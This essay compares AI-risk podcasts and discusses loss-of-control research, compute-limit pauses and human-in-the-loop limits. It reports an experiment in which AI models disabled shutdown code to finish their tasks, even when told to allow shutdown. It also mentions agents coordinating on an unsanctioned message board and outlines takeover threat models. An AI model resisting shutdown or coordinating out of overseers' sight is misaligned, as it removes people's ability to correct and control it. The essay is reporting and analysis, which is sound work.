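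Pause AI asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably. Elmore and Scott compared AI safety with the airline industry. The comparison works well for the burden of proof, since a manufacturer has to show that an aircraft is safe before it carries passengers. It works less well for learning from experience. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied crashes, and there might be nobody left to study a superintelligence's failure.

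They also discussed the pros and cons of limiting how much computing power developers may use to train a model. Inspectors can measure computing power, and the largest training runs need data centres that are hard to hide. But better algorithms achieve the same result with less computing power. If the amount needed halves every year, after three years a developer who keeps to the limit can train a model that would once have needed eight times as much. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit.

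A related problem is hardware overhang, one of the topics in Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*. If chips keep improving during a pause, developers could make a sudden leap when it ends, leaving people less time to notice problems than with gradual progress. This is a good reason to include chips in the agreement or to end the pause slowly. It is a reason not to pause at all only if safety researchers would learn little during the pause.

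Elmore and Scott also discussed whether and when it would be safe to end a pause. The answer depends partly on whether Yampolskiy is right that nobody can control a superintelligence. If he is, scientists would presumably never reach the consensus that Pause AI requires, and the pause would become a permanent ban. If he is wrong, a permanent ban would deny people the benefits of a safe superintelligence, including the protection from one another that Scott hoped for in 2017.

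### What it means to be in control

These proposals assume that people know what control is. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks that most writers on AI have never defined it. Scott interviewed him for two episodes in September 2026, mainly about *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, July 2026), which defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them.

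The goals must be plausibly attainable and require some action to achieve. Someone who hopes to win the lottery is not in control, because nobody can win reliably without cheating. Humanity is not in control of the sunrise either, because it will happen whatever people do.

This definition is about people getting what they want, while most others are about people restraining a machine. Among those others, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI undermines the people in charge of it, from passive loss, in which they stop supervising it properly. Loss can also come in a quick takeover or through a slow accumulation of weaknesses. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any machine gaining it, as when AI-generated fake evidence swamps a court and the court can no longer do its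 job.

Control also comes at several levels. Strategic goals are broad and long-term, tactical goals support them, and operational goals are the specific, often routine steps that carry out the tactics. A retailer's strategic goal might be to sell only online, its tactical goal to deliver within two days, and its operational goal to get a particular parcel onto a particular van. If software chooses the van, the retailer has handed over an operational decision but can still change its strategy. Losing control of operational decisions matters less as long as the people who set the strategy can see the results and change course.

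The danger is that the loss of control spreads upwards. In one of the paper's examples, a government relies on AI recommendations when deciding whether to use force, which may let the AI reshape the government's strategic goals. Scott and Chiodo also discussed AI in wartime decisions and the problems of putting a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must approve what the AI does.

The paper's account of how control works helps to explain those problems. Any system that pursues a goal has to repeatedly sense its surroundings, decide what to do and act. A human supervisor can fail at each stage. An officer who sees only what the AI has selected cannot sense what it left out. People who rely on AI for a long time may lose the skill to decide for themselves. An officer may also reach the right decision too late to stop the action.

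There is also a problem of capacity, which the paper explains with the cybernetician Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. Under this law, a system must be able to respond to the full range of disturbances it will meet. A heater that can't cope with a blizzard fails this test, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. Someone who takes a minute to check each decision can check 480 in an eight-hour day. If the AI makes 48,000 a day, 99% go unchecked, even though the organisation can truthfully say it has a human in the loop.

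Michael Gerlich, a professor at a Swiss business school and another of Scott's guests, has some evidence about the loss of skill. Younger people in his study depended more on AI tools and scored lower on critical thinking than older people. This is consistent with the worry but does not prove it, because the two age groups may differ for other reasons. If the worry is justified, it is also a problem for Russell's proposal, which relies on people judging well.

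One could easily object that the paper's definition is too broad, since it covers a swamped court as well as human extinction. Chin and colleagues accept that people have been losing control in this sense for a long time. They reply in effect that one should always ask who has lost control and at what level. This is sensible and would make many arguments about AI risk clearer. A swamped court, for example, has a serious problem, but it can still recover if it can hire more staff or change its rules of evidence.

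The definition also offers a partial answer to Yampolskiy, because people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling every AI. They could protect their food supply, courts and elections from many AI failures they cannot predict in detail. This looks promising for systems of roughly human ability or less. It would probably fail against an indifferent superintelligence by the paper's own standard, since no human institution could respond to everything such a machine might do. Even a kind superintelligence might leave people in the position of Yampolskiy's zoo animals, which are well fed but cannot set any goals beyond their cage.

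## The podcast's audience and its place among AI-risk podcasts

By late September 2026, Artificial Intelligence and You had 327 episodes and 396,300 downloads, or about 1,200 per episode. A download is a request for an episode's audio file, which many apps make automatically. A downloaded episode may therefore never be played, and someone with two devices may be counted twice. The show's page gives the total without explaining how the hosting company counts downloads.

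An average of 1,200 downloads per episode could come from 1,200 people who downloaded every episode or from almost 400,000 who downloaded only one, so it isn't a count of listeners. The audience is probably a small core of regulars and a larger number of people who came for a particular guest. Older episodes have also had years to collect downloads, so the average is a poor guide to how many people hear a new one.

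One other public audience figure comes from the podcast app Castbox, where Artificial Intelligence and You had 89 subscribers and 1,584 plays in October 2025. That is fewer than six plays per episode, but Castbox is only one of many podcast apps. Conversations on Applied AI lists the show among its resources, and the London Futurists podcast has described it to listeners. Both did so because Scott appeared on their programmes, so neither is an independent review.

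### How much of the show is about existential risk

The 50 episodes of Artificial Intelligence and You that Scott released between June 2025 and June 2026, numbered 262 to 311, are a fair sample of the podcast. An episode counts here as centred on existential risk if extinction, loss of control or the safety of superintelligence is the main subject of its description or of the guest's work. Six of the 50 qualify based on their titles and descriptions, two each with Dagan Shani, Craig Kaplan and Holly Elmore. Shani's second episode barely qualifies because he and Scott also discussed universal basic income and AI-generated pictures. The last nine episodes are listed by title alone, but their guests, who include an economic policymaker and a computational neuroscientist, do not suggest a focus on existential risk.

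Four more episodes are borderline. De Kai's two interviews touched on the "existential issues" that led him to write his book, a joint episode with London Futurists covered AI safety among other things, and the novelist Mark Peres discussed whether people can control advanced AI. Including these brings the share to one in five, about the same as in episodes 12 to 111 under a similarly loose rule. The arrival of ChatGPT therefore does not seem to have changed the mix much.

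Education had nine episodes, more than existential risk had under the strict rule. In the notes to one of them, Scott calls AI in education "so pivotal to the future of the human race", and in another he says that schools are training the generation that will save the world. He evidently sees education and existential risk as part of the same concern. But a teacher who listens to an episode about cheating and AI detectors will not learn from it why a superintelligence might be hard to switch off.

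The balance shifted between 3 August and late September 2026, when three of the eight episodes were about existential risk or loss of control. Scott introduced the interviews with Maurice Chiodo by mentioning a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Eight episodes are too few to show a lasting change, but they suggest that Scott follows the news.

New listeners can also go back to older episodes, and on 3 August Scott spent an hour encouraging them to. He picked out something interesting from each of the roughly 219 episodes since his previous retrospective, episode 100. He argued that the old interviews had lasted better than advice like "Become a prompt engineer", which he now calls "quaint and pointless". This is probably true of the interviews on risk. Stuart Russell's argument about fixed objectives, for example, does not depend on which chatbots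 are current.

### Four other podcasts

John Sherman, a former journalist with a Peabody and several Emmys, hosts The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity*. Like Scott, he wants to reach ordinary people, but his podcast is "solely about the threat of human extinction from AGI", and he promises listeners heroes, villains and things they can do. He puts the chance of doom at 75 to 80% within two to five years. In 2026 he interviewed Jeffrey Ladish, whose organisation, Palisade Research, gave AI models maths problems and then told them their computer was about to shut down. The models found the shutdown code and disabled it so that they could finish, which is, on a small scale, the paperclip machine's reason for resisting its off switch. Even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown, the models still disabled the code a meaningful share of the time.

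Sherman's guests vary, though his podcast has one subject. Jon Billow, whose firm installs electrical equipment in data centres, told him that because this equipment is scarce, a project promised within a year may take five to seven years. Billow regards the delay as time to prepare. Another guest, Elena Schlossberg, has fought data centres in Virginia since 2014 because of their power lines and the cost to local people.

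The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on AI risk, but its podcast is for people who know the field or want to join it. One episode in 2021 opened with advertisements for three policy jobs at the institute. The podcast covers technical proposals at length, and recent guests include Nora Ammann, of the British government's research agency ARIA, who discussed how to steer a slow takeoff. It sometimes shares a guest with Scott's show, but the two cover different topics. The computer scientist Maya Ackerman discussed machine creativity on both. Her topics on the institute's podcast included how alignment affects creativity, according to the list of related episodes in *Roman Yampolskiy on Shoggoth, Scaling Laws, and Evidence for AI being Uncontrollable*. She and Scott talked about AI as a humble collaborator and about opera singing.

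London Futurists is the most similar to Scott's show. Its hosts, David Wood and Calum Chace, have both been his guests. Chace (2022), in *Podcast on AI and related technologies*, describes episodes that last about half an hour and are "not confrontational" in style. They cover an even wider range of topics than Scott's, including longevity, quantum computing and why nobody has found aliens. In the summer of 2025, London Futurists featured Scott between episodes on hydrogen cars and cold fusion.

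Scott, Wood and Chace made that episode together and released it on both podcasts in late July 2025. According to Artificial Intelligence and You, they discussed AI agents, safety and security, effects on social cohesion, and the decentralisation of control. London Futurists' title for the episode, *AI agents, AI safety, and AI boycotts, with Peter Scott*, also mentions boycotts. Scott told his listeners that he follows every episode of London Futurists and that they should too. The exchange may have won each show some new listeners, but probably few who had never thought about the future of AI.

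Longview's *The Last Invention* is a documentary series about the seventy-year effort to build thinking machines. Longview credits six people with reporting and producing a single 2026 episode, an interview with Daniel Moreno-Gama, who is the subject of a criminal complaint. The interview is about how he came to believe that AGI must be stopped for humanity to survive. The journalists say they aim for "intellectual humility", and Longview gave one episode to Ed Zitron, Gary Marcus and Arvind Narayanan, three critics of the claims people make for AI. EnterpriseAM's review, *Will AI be humanity's last invention?*, says the hosts "make the apocalypse sound entertaining".

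A documentary can present a warning and a reply to it together, so that listeners can compare them. Scott has also interviewed sceptics, including Michael Wooldridge and Oren Etzioni, but his listeners may hear the two sides months apart. However, a documentary series ends, and by August 2026 the Longview feed was carrying a series about street homelessness, while Scott was still producing an episode about AI every week.

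### One guest on three shows

Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that nobody can control a superintelligence, has appeared on Scott's show, on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, and on The Great Simplification, which is mainly about energy and ecology. The differences between these interviews show how much each host expects listeners to know.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), Lucas Perry asked how the halting problem applies to real systems. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine whether every possible program will eventually stop. Yampolskiy cited a generalisation, Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can settle every question about how an arbitrary program behaves. He said that if aliens sent us the code for a superintelligence, we could not tell by looking at it whether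 the system was friendly, and that it might run for ten minutes without trouble but decide to kill us after eleven.

Yampolskiy acknowledged the obvious objection that engineers design their programs rather than receive them from aliens. He answered that most AGI projects do no safety work, so their code might as well be arbitrary. This answer is not very convincing. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works on every program, but people can still prove things about a particular program, especially one they wrote to be easy to check. Whether anyone could write a superintelligence that way is a practical question outside the theorem's scope.

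Perry also questioned whether people need full explanations. He pointed out that adults simplify what they tell small children, and good parents still look after their children's interests. Yampolskiy agreed, but said that someone who relies on such an adviser has given up control. Perry then raised iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal to build a series of increasingly capable AIs in which the earlier ones help keep the next aligned. Yampolskiy called it "a great proposal", but thought that every extra step adds chances for error and that people don't agree on the values it should preserve. A newcomer could follow the part about parents, but would probably be lost when Perry mentioned "multi-multi", the problem of aligning many AIs with many people.

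Yampolskiy's later appearances on the Future of Life Institute's podcast were also for informed listeners. *Roman Yampolskiy on Objections to AI Safety* covers how much risk a civilisation should accept and whether anyone will ever know who was right about AI. *Roman Yampolskiy on Shoggoth, Scaling Laws, and Evidence for AI being Uncontrollable* (2024) opens with the question of whether AI is like a Shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories that some researchers use to represent what lies behind a chatbot's friendly manner.

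Nate Hagens, the host of The Great Simplification, described himself to Yampolskiy in September 2026 as "very naive on this topic" and asked for an example of why predictability matters. Yampolskiy answered that engineers can check that a flight-booking AI never picks a flight that leaves after the traveller needs to arrive, but nobody can list in advance the right checks for an AI that invents new physics. Hagens also asked whether shortages of energy and metals might halt AI first, which Yampolskiy doubted because the systems are already close to human level. Other questions were more personal, such as where people would find meaning without work and whether Yampolskiy had children.

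Hagens asked Yampolskiy a useful beginner's question, whether he had changed his estimate of a 99% chance of human extinction. Yampolskiy said the figure "just represents the impossibility" of building a superintelligence that people control. The figure also applies only if somebody builds a general superintelligence, so it is a different kind of estimate from Sherman's 75 to 80%, which is tied to a date.

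But a beginner can't easily challenge an expert. In The Great Simplification's episode *Don't Build Gods*, Yampolskiy told Hagens that he had met no real counterargument and knew of no proposed solution that could scale. Hagens disputed neither claim, though Perry had offered a counterargument and a proposed solution in 2021. Yampolskiy also said that thousands of AI agents had worked together in the Hugging Face incident. The episode's notes refer to 700 agents coordinating on an unsanctioned message board, but few listeners will have checked them.

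Scott was well placed to do both jobs because he has a computer science degree, makes his show for beginners, and by March 2024 was interviewing Yampolskiy for the third time. According to Artificial Intelligence and You, the second half of that interview covered how people should respond to unsafe AI development, what Yampolskiy would do with infinite resources, and the threat that his coffee cup poses to humanity. Listeners could be curious about any of these topics without technical knowledge. The list of topics doesn't show whether Scott pressed him as hard as Perry had.

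### Whether breadth helps

Scott's show may reach people who would probably never look for a podcast about human extinction. Someone who follows it for its interviews about schools may hear Holly Elmore call for a ban on superintelligence a few weeks later. Hagens may reach even more such people, because his other guests that autumn talked about bats, the oil market and plants.

Suppose a broad show and a risk-only show each have 1,000 listeners, and 600 of the broad show's listeners have never heard the case for existential risk, compared with 100 of the other's. One episode on the subject would introduce the case to 600 people on the broad show and 100 on the risk-only show. Over a year, though, the risk-only show could return to the subject 50 times and the broad show perhaps six. The broad show is better if the first hearing matters most, but worse if people change their minds only after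 hearing an argument repeatedly.

A show's breadth may also affect how serious the danger seems. A host who spends more time on education than on extinction may give listeners the mistaken impression that extinction is the smaller worry, which nobody could get from Sherman. Listeners to a broad show can also skip the alarming episodes. But people may find it easier to trust a host who is interested in AI's benefits and has no campaign to promote.

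Risk-only shows can reach outsiders as well. Schlossberg had been fighting data centres for 12 years when Sherman explained the case that AI could cause human extinction, which she had not heard presented that way before. She doubted that AI would become self-aware but accepted that it could make mistakes fast enough and on a large enough scale to end humanity. She compared this to *WarGames*, in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war, rather than to *The Terminator*. Her reaction is encouraging for Sherman's approach, but she is only one person and came as a guest.

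Most people may not need an introduction to AI risk. In his notes to his interview with the filmmaker Daniel Roher, Sherman refers to polls in which roughly 80% of people already agree that there is a risk, and suggests that they don't feel they can do anything about it. If so, the most useful episodes on any show are those that give listeners something to do, such as Scott's second interview with Elmore, which ended with how to get involved.

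None of the figures these podcasts publish can settle the question. Total downloads do not show who listened, what they believed beforehand or whether they changed their minds. Downloads for each episode would help a little, by showing whether Scott's regular listeners skip the episodes about risk. A proper test would randomly assign people to a broad show or a risk-only one, then ask them some months later what they thought and what they had done.

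Without such a test, the case for breadth seems slightly stronger for Scott's show. Sherman and the Future of Life Institute already give the warning at length, and another podcast like theirs would mostly attract people who have heard it. The case is weaker when the guest is Yampolskiy, since people who have never heard of Scott can find Yampolskiy on Lex Fridman's podcast or on a business technology programme such as Info-Tech's *How Superintelligent AI Could Destroy Us All*.
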